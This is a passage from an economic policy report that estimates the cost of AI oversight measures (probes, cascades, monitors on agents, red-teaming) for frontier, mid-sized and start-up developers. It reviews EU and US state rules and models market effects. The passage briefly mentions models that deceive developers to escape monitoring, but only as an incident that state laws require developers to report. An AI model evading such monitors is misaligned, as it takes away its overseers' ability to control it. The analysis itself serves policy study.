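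We assume that each firm spends half its serving budget on conversations and half on agents. The results, in millions of dollars a year, are:

| Firm and design | Training filter | Conversation checks | Agent checks | Fixed costs | Total | Share of computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, cascade | 0.14 | 30 | 60 | 6.5 | 97 | 0.5% |
| Frontier, small monitor | 1.4 | 450 | 1,200 | 6.5 | 1,658 | 8.3% |
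| Frontier, strong monitor | 14 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 6.5 | 5,421 | 27% |
| Mid-sized, cascade | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 1.1% |
| Mid-sized, small monitor | 0.08 | 13.5 | 36 | 4.0 | 54 | 8.9% |
| Mid-sized, strong monitor | 0.84 | 90 | 72 | 4.0 | 167 | 28% |
| Start-up, cascade | none | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 17% |
| Start-up, small monitor | none | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 43% |
| Start-up, strong monitor | none | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 106% |

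With the cascade, the mid-sized developer spends about twice the share of its computing budget on oversight that the frontier laboratory does. The shares are nearly equal under the other two designs, because both firms then spend most of their oversight money on checks whose cost grows with use.

The start-up's share is far higher in every row, for two reasons. Its fixed costs equal 16% of its computing budget, compared with 0.7% for the mid-sized developer and 0.03% for the frontier laboratory. It also spends its whole budget on serving, so a check that adds 10% to serving costs adds 10% to its total, but only 3% to the totals of the other two firms.

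If the start-up had to run the mid-sized developer's full programme, it would cost $4 million a year, twice what the start-up pays for the model.

The training filter adds little to either developer's total. Even the most compute-intensive version uses 0.14% of the mid-sized developer's computing budget, and half that share of the frontier laboratory's.

A start-up that uses a model through an API can't normally access the model's activations, so it can't use a probe, but it can monitor for a similar price by using a very small language model to check everything. At Anthropic's prices, a 300-token question and a 700-token answer cost about 1.5 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 could process both, along with 1,000 tokens of instructions, for 0.02 cents, or 1.3% as much.

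The start-up also pays more for each token its monitor reads than the company that runs the model does. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, so customers paid, on average, more than five times what the computing cost. At that ratio, a check that costs a customer $100,000 at list price might cost Anthropic less than $20,000.

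### When fixed and variable costs are equal

Fixed and variable costs are equal when:

serving budget = fixed costs ÷ overhead on serving

If half the budget goes to conversations and half to agents, the overhead on serving is 1.5% for the cascade, 27.5% for the small monitor and 90% for the strong one. We can leave out the training filter because it uses so little compute.

| Design | Serving budget at which a mid-sized developer's costs are equal | Serving budget at which a start-up's costs are equal |
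|---|---|---|
| Cascade with probes | $268 million | $21 million |
| Small monitor on everything | $15 million | $1.1 million |
| Strong monitor on everything | $4.5 million | $0.35 million |

Below these budgets, a developer spends more on fixed costs than on running the monitors. The mid-sized developer's serving budget of $180 million is below the threshold for the cascade. Fixed costs make up about 60% of its oversight bill, compared with 7% for the frontier laboratory and 91% for the start-up.

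Cheaper monitors therefore lower everyone's bill but raise the share that is fixed. When the mid-sized developer switches from the small monitor to the cascade, its total falls from $54 million to $6.7 million, while the fixed part stays at $4 million. Doubling the cascade's efficiency would then cut the frontier laboratory's bill by almost half, the mid-sized developer's by a fifth and the start-up's by about 4%.

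A growing company can pass the break-even point quickly. MiniMax's cost of sales rose 258% in a year. At that rate, a serving budget of $180 million would reach $268 million in less than four months.

### Which assumptions matter most

The choice of monitor has by far the largest effect on cost, since running a strong monitor on everything costs 60 times as much as running the cascade. The overhead also depends heavily on the monitor's price relative to the guarded model's. If the small monitor that reads everything is Haiku 5.5 and the model it guards is Opus 5.5, the overhead falls from 15% to 1.3% for conversations and from 40% to about 3% for agents.

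| Firm | Running costs with the original small monitor | Running costs at Haiku's price |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | $1.65 billion | $130 million |
| Mid-sized developer | $50 million | $4 million |
| Start-up | $550,000 | $43,000 |

This brings the price of a monitor that reads everything close to that of the cascade. But the monitor may miss more, since OpenAI found that stronger models were better at judging agents' actions. List prices are also an imperfect guide to computing cost, because a company may earn a larger margin on one model than on another.

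For smaller firms, the number of staff matters almost as much. If a mid-sized developer needed 29 people full-time for a year, its fixed costs would rise from $4 million to $9.5 million, and oversight with the cascade would take 2% of its computing budget instead of 1.1%. If the start-up needed two full-time engineers instead of half of one, its share would rise from 17% to 36%. The frontier laboratory's share would stay at about 0.5% even with a team of 29.

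Monitoring more areas of harm raises both kinds of cost. Suppose a developer monitors ten areas instead of one, using a shared classifier that brings the overhead for conversations to 7%, and pays for new rules, labels and red-teaming in each area. With the cascade, the total cost rises to 1.5% of the computing budget for the frontier laboratory and 3.9% for the mid-sized developer. The 3.9% figure may be too high, because one team of specialists could probably write the rules for several related areas.

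The estimate also leaves out agents that work for the developer's own staff. If a frontier laboratory spent a tenth of its research and training budget on running such agents, and monitored them at the 20% overhead that OpenAI has reported, the monitoring would cost $280 million a year, nearly three times its whole bill for the cascade. For the mid-sized developer, the same assumptions give $8.4 million, which would more than double its bill.

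The split between conversations and agents matters less. If agents took 90% of the serving budget instead of half, the overhead would rise from 1.5% to 1.9% with the cascade and from 27.5% to 37.5% with the small monitor. With the strong monitor, it would fall from 90% to 82%.

A firm does not have to use the same design for everything. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavy monitoring only where a mistake would do serious harm. They contrast an agent that summarizes meeting notes with one that checks whether a loan application meets the rules. If a fifth of the start-up's agent work were risky, using the strong monitor on that fifth and the cheapest one on the rest would cost $176,000 a year instead of $800,000. But someone would first have to decide which work is risky, and mistaking risky work for safe work would leave a dangerous agent with the weaker check.

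### Wrong refusals and delays

Refusing a harmless request also costs money. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion a year at that rate. If 0.05% of requests are wrongly refused and the company loses only the revenue from those requests, it loses about $23 million a year. This is close to the $30 million the frontier laboratory pays to run the cascade on conversations. At 0.38%, the rate for Anthropic's first classifiers, the loss would be $176 million.

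These figures are too high in one way, because some refusals are justified and many customers pay a monthly fee regardless of refusals. But a customer who gets too many refusals may cancel, which costs the developer far more than one lost request. A customer who sends ten requests a day would get about two refusals a year at the lower rate and fourteen at the higher one.

When a monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent needs extra steps to finish its session. The example session in the previous section had 100 steps and cost $1.89. Suppose the monitor reviews 30 of those steps and each wrong block leads to five extra steps. With both stages of Anthropic's classifier, which wrongly block 0.4% of actions, the extra steps add 0.6% to the cost of the session. With the first stage alone, which wrongly blocks 8.5%, they add 13%. Running the cheapest agent check adds 2%.

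Delays can cost more than the computing. If each of the 30 reviews takes two seconds, the session lasts a minute longer. If a programmer who costs $100 an hour spends that minute waiting, the delay costs $1.67, nearly as much as the agent itself. It costs little if the programmer does something else while the agent works, as many do. Where the monitor replaces manual approval, it probably saves time, since approving 30 actions at five seconds each would take two and a half minutes.

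## Who is required by law to run such checks?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States requires developers to run a monitor. They require large developers to assess and reduce the dangers of their models and to report what they have done. Monitors are one way to do this, and some developers may find it hard to comply without them. But developers choose which monitor to use, and that choice can change the computing bill 60-fold.

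China comes closer to such an order. Its 2024 standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* directs providers to filter all their training data for illegal content. The methods it names include classification models, keyword lists and manual spot checks.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for model providers apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs qualifies, and the European Commission can designate others, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose such risks.

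Running 10²⁵ FLOPs at the speed of the training runs in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 5 million chip-hours, which cost $15 million at $3 per chip-hour. Many companies far from the frontier can afford that.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or make it easier to contest. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*).

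*Article 55* (RGPD) requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office was due to begin full enforcement a year later (ComplexDiscovery).

### What counts as an appropriate safeguard

The EU's Code of Practice gives more detail. It is voluntary, but under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

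The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits its signatories to "appropriate" safety mitigations. It gives eight examples, including filtering training data and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. A developer could instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or give access only to vetted users.

However, the mitigations must be robust against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. Refusal training alone might not meet this requirement, since most of Anthropic's machine-written jailbreaks worked on a model without classifiers. A monitor is of little use for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the monitor. Filtering the training data may be the better choice for such models.

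The chapter also notes that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. It defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. If the largest developers all run probes and cascades, a smaller one may therefore have trouble arguing that it needs neither. But the chapter welcomes alternatives that are equally safe and more efficient, so a small developer doesn't have to copy an expensive monitor if it can prove that a cheaper one is as safe.

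Signatories must also test how well their safeguards hold up under attack, which adds to their costs. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations and normally requires independent outside evaluators. These are fixed costs, like the cost of red-teaming in the previous section.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as a "safe reference model" and scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences. The developer must also have built the reference model or have access to its parameters and all the other information needed for a full risk assessment. A large company releasing a smaller version of its own model can easily meet this condition, but a newcomer with an equally harmless model may have no reference model to compare it with.

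One passage comes closer to requiring a check of training data. To prevent sabotage, signatories look for signs that somebody has tampered with the data, or use another method that achieves the same goal. They don't need a model for this, because ordinary software can detect whether a file has changed since the developer collected it, although it won't find a web page that was malicious from the start. The requirement also doesn't apply to models less capable than at least one open-weight model, which exempts most developers far behind the frontier.

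### Relief for smaller firms

The chapter has lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in the EU have fewer than 250 employees, and for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both must also stay below financial limits. These firms may put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, ask the Office for help with evaluations, and make one board member, rather than a committee, responsible for overseeing risk.

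This reduces paperwork, but a firm of 100 people makes the same commitment to appropriate safeguards as Google. In the previous section's estimate for a mid-sized developer, building monitors and red-teaming them made up more than half of the fixed costs, and the relief doesn't cover either one. Help from the AI Office could save a small firm some of the cost of testing, depending on how many requests the Office's staff can handle. The experts who led the drafting thought the Office's AI safety unit needed to grow to 100 people.

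### High-risk systems

Another part of the AI Act covers AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan. It has no compute threshold, so a start-up that builds such a system on another company's model has to comply, even if it has never trained a model.

Two of the legal duties concern oversight. The system must automatically record events while it runs, and the companies that supply and use it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The system must also allow a person to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, and override or stop it.

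The EU AI Act requires oversight by people, so a company can add an AI monitor but can't replace the human overseer with it. This may not be the safest arrangement, since Anthropic's monitor stopped far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. Because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, the Act also requires suppliers to design systems so that overseers can remain aware of this tendency. That awareness probably won't keep a reviewer alert after fifty requests.

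Logging needs little computation. The Act requires a record of relevant events, not necessarily the full text, so storage should cost even less than the previous section's estimate.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

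The Commission estimated the cost of the high-risk rules when it proposed the Act in April 2021:

| Cost | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, for an average system worth €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verifying that the system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Human oversight by the company using the system | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

For the supplier, the first two rows add up to 5–9% of the system's value. The figures are based on a study by outside consultants, who estimated the hours each task would take and multiplied them by an hourly wage.

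The oversight figure looks low for systems that make many decisions, since it would pay for about a month of a reviewer's time at the $100,000 a year we assumed. The estimate also leaves out the cost of testing a large model or guarding it against jailbreaks, because it predates the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU added during later negotiations.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times the EU threshold. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

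The large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, including safeguards, cybersecurity and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, but none mentions a filter or a monitor. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

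Developers must follow the framework they publish. If a company writes in its framework that it runs classifiers on all conversations about weapons, it is legally required to run them. New York can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

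This gives developers a reason to promise little. The fines are also small compared with the cost of monitoring at a frontier laboratory, which we estimated at $30 million a year for the cheapest conversation checks and $3 billion for the strongest. A company that considered only the fines might prefer to pay them, but companies also have to consider their reputations and possible lawsuits.

Reporting rules could reward a developer for monitoring less. In all three states, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 15 days from discovering the incident in California, and 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe it happened in New York and Illinois. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

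Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

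Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must know frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit makes it harder for a developer to promise a monitor and not run it. But it tests whether a developer follows its own framework, so one with a weak framework could still pass.

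New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws. Each developer pays a pro rata share, so the smallest would pay much less than the largest if the states divide the cost in proportion to revenue, but the same amount if they divide it equally.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers could give up that much business, and running separate safeguards for each state would make little sense, so the strictest of the three laws will probably shape what companies do nationwide.

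### Federal testing before release

No federal law requires monitors either. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is less voluntary in practice, since the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now effectively need a licence.

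A delayed release could cost a developer far more than the monitors. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, so a product that brings in a tenth of its sales earns about $90 million a week. That is nearly as much as a frontier laboratory's cheapest set of checks would cost in a year, which we estimated at $97 million. If better monitors made a delay less likely, they could easily save more than they cost.

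### Who has to comply

| Rule | Applies to | Exempt or lighter duties | What it means for computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Models above 10²⁵ FLOPs, or designated by the Commission | Less paperwork for small firms | Testing and "appropriate" safeguards, with monitors as one option |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Suppliers and users of AI for sensitive purposes, whatever their size | Simpler documentation for small firms | Storage for logs; people do the required oversight |
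| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOPs | Only a short report, incident reports and a few other duties below $500 million in revenue | Whatever checks the developer's own framework promises |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same, and academic research at New York universities is exempt | Same, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same revenue threshold | Same as New York, with yearly audits from 2028 |

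A firm could write the short report for smaller frontier developers in an afternoon, because it contains little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it.

Of the three firms in the previous section, the frontier laboratory spends $1.4 billion a year on final training runs. If all of that went into one model, it would pay for about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the laboratory would have to comply with every law in the table that covers models. The mid-sized developer spends $84 million, enough for about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is well above the European threshold but below the American one. With chips that did twice as much work per dollar, the developer would pass the American threshold too.

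The start-up does not train its own large model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies another company's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. The start-up will therefore normally have direct duties only if its product is a high-risk system.

The American thresholds deliberately spare smaller companies. SB 53 states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so it would be of little use to a large laboratory that hoped to hold back small rivals. But the California legislature also notes that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that it may then need to pass further laws.

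### Staying below the threshold

A threshold can discourage growth if crossing it is expensive, but crossing the American revenue threshold probably costs too little to make a developer turn away customers. Suppose a developer that reaches $500 million in revenue has to hire two people at $250,000 each to write the framework and reports, and pays $300,000 for an audit. This comes to $800,000, or 0.16% of its revenue, not counting the states' fees.

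A fast-growing firm may not have much time to prepare. If its revenue grew as fast as MiniMax's cost of sales did, revenue would rise from $200 million to $500 million in about nine months. The firm's duties as a large developer would begin the following calendar year, and Illinois's audit requirement would apply at least 90 days after that.

The EU threshold is more likely to affect developers' decisions, because it applies to much cheaper models. We estimated the fixed costs of oversight at $4 million a year for a mid-sized developer monitoring one area of harm. That is 27% of the $15 million it costs to train a model at the EU threshold, but less than 3% of the $150 million at the US threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs might well shorten it by a tenth. The model would be slightly worse, but the developer would avoid the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designated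 the model anyway.

This comparison probably overstates the incentive. Many developers would test and monitor their models even if no law required it, because customers expect it. A model near the threshold also may not be dangerous enough to need every item in the estimate.

### Duties that arrive by contract

Laws can also affect firms below the thresholds through the companies they do business with. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

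A bank that builds a high-risk system around a start-up's component for checking loan applications will want logs, test results and a way for its staff to stop the software. The Code of Practice similarly encourages makers of systemic-risk models to cooperate with firms that build on them and to share information about risks, sometimes through formal agreements. A model maker can also require its customers to run certain checks as a condition of access.

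A contract can be stricter than the law, since a cautious bank may ask for more than it needs. Neither the EU's systemic-risk rules nor any of the three state laws requires the start-up to have an audit, but a bank's contract could. Contracts can also duplicate costs. We assumed that the start-up pays $50,000 a year for one outside audit. If five banks each required a separate audit, it would pay $250,000, or 12.5% of its computing spending.

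## Why might oversight costs favour the largest developers?

A law or contract can impose the same oversight requirements on every developer and still favour the largest ones, because a small firm has fewer sales from which to recover a fixed cost. If some firms can't recover it, they leave the market or never enter, and the remaining firms share the customers.

### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

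Economists often study this with the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price depends on the total. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) uses a version with identical firms. The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the price at which customers stop buying, and b is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Each firm pays a fixed cost F, plus c for each unit it produces.

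When n firms compete, each produces (a − c) ÷ (b(n + 1)) units, and:

profit per firm before the fixed cost = (a − c)² ÷ (b(n + 1)²)

This profit shrinks quickly as n grows, because more firms share the customers and the price falls as well. New firms enter as long as the profit covers F. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of firms the market can support:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

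In the lecture slides *Oligopoly*, Sun (2016) works through an example with a = 10, b = 1, c = 2 and F = 3. After paying the fixed cost, a single firm earns 13, two firms earn 4.11 each and three earn 1 each. If a fourth firm entered, each would lose 0.44, so the fourth stays out. The formula gives 3.6 firms, which rounds down to 3.

Suppose (a − c)/√b is 100. With a fixed cost of 100, the market supports 100/10 − 1 = 9 firms. If the fixed cost rises to 144, the result is 100/12 − 1 = 7.3, so the market supports only seven. For equal firms, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 1,111 to 1,429. If b is 1, the gap between price and unit cost widens from 10 to 12.5, while total output falls only from 90 to 87.5.

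A variable cost raises c instead. Suppose a is 150, c is 50 and the fixed cost stays at 100. A 1% overhead raises c to 50.5, which lowers n + 1 by 0.5%. The overhead gives no firm an advantage over another, but customers buy less at the higher price, so the market supports slightly fewer firms. A 40% overhead, our estimate for a mid-priced monitor that reads an agent's whole session before every action, would raise c to 70. The market would then support seven firms, the same number as after the 44% rise in the fixed cost.

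Having fewer firms is not necessarily worse for society as a whole. A new firm takes some of its customers from existing firms, yet it has to pay the fixed cost again. Mankiw and Whinston show that seven firms can enter a market where three would be best. In our example with nine firms, their formula puts the best number between three and four. But they also show that the result can reverse when customers value variety, as they probably do with AI models that differ in style and strengths.

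### Adding oversight to the cost of training

In the formula, n + 1 is proportional to 1/√F, so a 1% rise in the fixed cost F lowers n + 1 by about 0.5%. Oversight would have this effect if it added $10 million to a fixed cost of $1 billion. The effect would be far smaller for a fixed cost of $14 billion, which is what we estimated a frontier laboratory spends each year on computing for research and training.

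Training costs already keep most firms from building frontier models. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, report that the cost of training the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They cite an estimate of $630 million for Google's first Gemini model. Once a company has trained such a model, each additional answer costs little (economies of scale), and the company can adapt the same model to copyediting, programming or health advice (economies of scope). Vipra and Korinek therefore expect a few well-funded laboratories to build the frontier models, with intense competition among developers of less advanced ones.

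Oversight costs could matter more behind the frontier, where fixed costs are lower. The table shows the effect of adding either $4 million or $10 million to each firm's fixed costs in four markets that each support nine firms. The $4 million figure is our estimate of what a mid-sized developer would spend to monitor one area of harm. We have not rounded the results to whole firms, because then even a tiny increase in cost would appear to remove one.

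| Fixed cost before oversight | Firms after adding $4 million | Firms after adding $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8.98 | 8.95 |
| $100 million | 8.81 | 8.53 |
| $25 million | 8.28 | 7.45 |
| $5 million | 6.45 | 4.77 |

The last row is less realistic than it looks. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online edition, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. But the $5 million excludes the research before the final training run. If the final run accounts for about a fifth of total research computing, as at MiniMax, the fixed cost is around $25 million before salaries.

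Even our mid-sized developer, modelled on MiniMax, is closer to the top of the table. It spends about $420 million a year on computing for research and training, so $4 million for oversight adds only 1%. The firms at risk are those that train models for a few tens of millions of dollars or less, but the American state laws exempt many of them from most duties.

Cheaper training makes it easier to enter the market, but it could also make oversight a larger share of a new firm's costs. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. The fixed cost of oversight consists mostly of salaries and will probably fall more slowly. If it stayed at $10 million, it would grow from 1% of the training cost to 8%.

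### How concentrated is the market?

In 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products 30% and Google's 7%, according to Vipra and Korinek's paper. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated when the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. These three shares alone bring the total to 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and if we count the two as one supplier, the total is at least 4,810.

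The leading firms have changed since then, which shows that a concentrated market can change leaders within three years. Anthropic was so small in 2023 that those figures included it under "others". Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 news report that OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $46 billion a year.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI isn't a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. They see about four firms at the frontier and several open-weight developers about six months behind. A frontier laboratory can therefore charge a monopoly price only for capabilities that open-weight models lack, and only for a short time.

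How concentrated the market is depends on which models count as competitors. Four frontier firms of equal size would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500. If those four shared only half the market and ten other firms shared the rest equally, the index would be 875. A customer who needs the best available model for difficult programming can choose only among the four frontier firms, while one who wants to summarize emails can probably use any of the fourteen.

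Falling prices also suggest competition. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Anthropic's price for its Opus models fell from $15 for version 4.1 to $4 for version 5.5.

However, a price can fall a long way and still be far above cost. In early 2024, Vipra and Korinek thought that OpenAI and Google barely covered the cost of running their models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid more than five times what it spent on computing to serve them. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has a monopoly, because firms in the Cournot model need to charge more than their unit cost to pay for F, and most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and training.

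When all research spending is counted, the leading laboratories' fixed costs are larger than their cost of serving customers. This weakens one of Goldstein and Salib's arguments, which counts only the final training run, a small part of that spending. They compare a run of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with about $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and $13 billion in revenue, and conclude that the fixed cost is too small to keep others out.

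Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), the published version of their paper, still describes fierce competition among the leading firms, as well as economies of scale and scope that may increase concentration. Whether the market stays competitive or becomes more concentrated, the cost of training affects how many firms compete at the frontier far more than the cost of monitors does.

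### Access to activations

Large developers may also get better or cheaper oversight for other reasons, such as having access to their models' activations. A start-up that uses another firm's model through an API can't run a probe because it lacks this access.

Sending the activations to customers would be difficult. In the example from Cunningham and colleagues, the model produces about 188,000 activations per token. At two bytes each, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would produce 377 megabytes of activations, compared with about 4 kilobytes of text. Activations from a single layer would still take up 8 megabytes. Providers probably also worry that competitors could use the activations to copy the model. Running a customer's probe on the provider's own servers would be more practical.

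The start-up could instead use an open-weight model. Whoever runs such a model can read all its activations, and training a probe on them is cheap if somebody has already labelled the examples. But the start-up would then need chips and skilled engineers to run the model itself, and the model might be several months behind the best ones.

Switching from a very small language model to a system with a probe may not save enough to be worthwhile. The small model adds about 1.3% to the serving cost when it checks every conversation, compared with about 1% for the system with a probe. For a start-up that spends $1 million a year serving conversations, the switch would save about $3,000 a year.

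The start-up might lose more in accuracy, although the evidence is mixed. Reflection AI's hacking probe found more harmful passages than a large language model did, but in McKenzie and colleagues' tests the best language model did better than the best probe.

### Paying cost price or list price

A laboratory that monitors its own coding agent pays only for the compute, while a rival that builds an agent on the laboratory's API pays the list price for the tokens its monitor uses.

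In our example of a session with 100 actions, the agent cost $1.89 at Anthropic's prices, and a mid-priced monitor that read everything added $0.74. If the list price is five times the cost of computing, the same session costs the two firms:

| | Laboratory | Rival on its API |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $0.38 | $1.89 |
| Monitor | $0.15 | $0.74 |
| Total | $0.53 | $2.63 |

The monitor widens the cost gap between the developer and its rival from $1.51 to $2.10. But most of that gap existed without the monitor, because the rival also pays the list price for the agent. A rival that can survive the original gap probably has something else to offer, such as a better product for a particular trade. With the cheapest monitor, which adds 2% to costs, the gap would grow by 3 cents.

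A monitor doesn't have to come from the company that made the guarded model, so the rival can buy the cheapest one that works well enough or run an open-weight model on rented chips. Large customers may also negotiate discounts, so the list price may overstate what they pay.

### Learning from more traffic

A developer with more customers also finds out sooner how well its monitor works. If a monitor wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless conversations, the developer needs about 770,000 conversations to measure this rate to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. ChatGPT received that many messages in 27 seconds in mid-2025, while a start-up with 10,000 conversations a day would need 11 weeks.

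Real attacks are harder to collect. If one conversation in a million were a serious attack, ChatGPT would receive 2,500 a day and the start-up would receive one every 100 days. The start-up could hardly measure how many attacks its monitor missed or notice when attackers changed their methods.

But extra data becomes less useful as it accumulates. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a developer with 100 times the traffic gets a measurement only ten times as precise. Even Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test its action monitor on, so it added synthetic cases. A start-up can also write synthetic cases, and it can improve a probe with just a few dozen examples of the text it wants to monitor.

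Goldstein and Salib argue that user data hardly matters in AI. Developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, so the quality of the problems matters more than the number of users. They also mention that OpenAI once made a model too flattering by training it too much on users' preferences. But their argument is about making models more capable, and it applies less well to monitors, because a monitor has to recognize what real attackers do, and attackers try hardest where there are the most users or the strongest models.

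### Raising rivals' costs

If oversight costs a small firm more than a large one, the large firm might profit from making every firm pay for it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why this can be a better strategy than selling below cost to drive competitors out, which loses money at once and may never earn it back. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need large reserves of money, and it can gain immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because the rivals produce less and the price rises.

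Their examples include product standards and other regulations. A mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. They also mention an industry-wide wage agreement that, by one economist's analysis, hurt small firms more than large ones because the small firms relied more on labour and less on machines.

In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm competes with many small ones. Raising the small firms' costs is profitable for the dominant firm if doing so raises the price it can charge for its current output by more than it raises its own average cost. This is more likely when customers have few alternatives and keep buying at the higher price.

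We can see the same effect in the Cournot model with two firms. By Sun's formula, the first firm produces (a − 2c₁ + c₂) ÷ 3 when b is 1, where c₁ is its own unit cost and c₂ is its rival's. With a = 100, the results are:

| | Large firm's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Price | Large firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| The rule costs both the same | 42 | 42 | 61.3 | 374 | 374 |
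| The rule costs the rival more | 41 | 44 | 61.7 | 427 | 312 |

If the rule adds the same amount to both firms' unit costs, both lose. In this example, the large firm gains only if its rival's unit cost rises more than twice as much as its own. The increases will not normally differ that much between two developers that run their own models with similar monitors, but they easily could between a laboratory and a rival that buys tokens at five times the laboratory's cost. The argument seems strongest for products such as coding agents, where laboratories compete with their own customers. Even there, a laboratory that drives away customers also loses the money they pay for its model.

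Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a rule that raises every firm's fixed cost by the same amount can also help some firms. In the earlier example, nine firms each earned 100 before paying a fixed cost of 100, so none made a profit. When the fixed cost rose to 144, two firms left. With fewer competitors, the remaining seven each earned 156 before paying the fixed cost and made a profit of 12.
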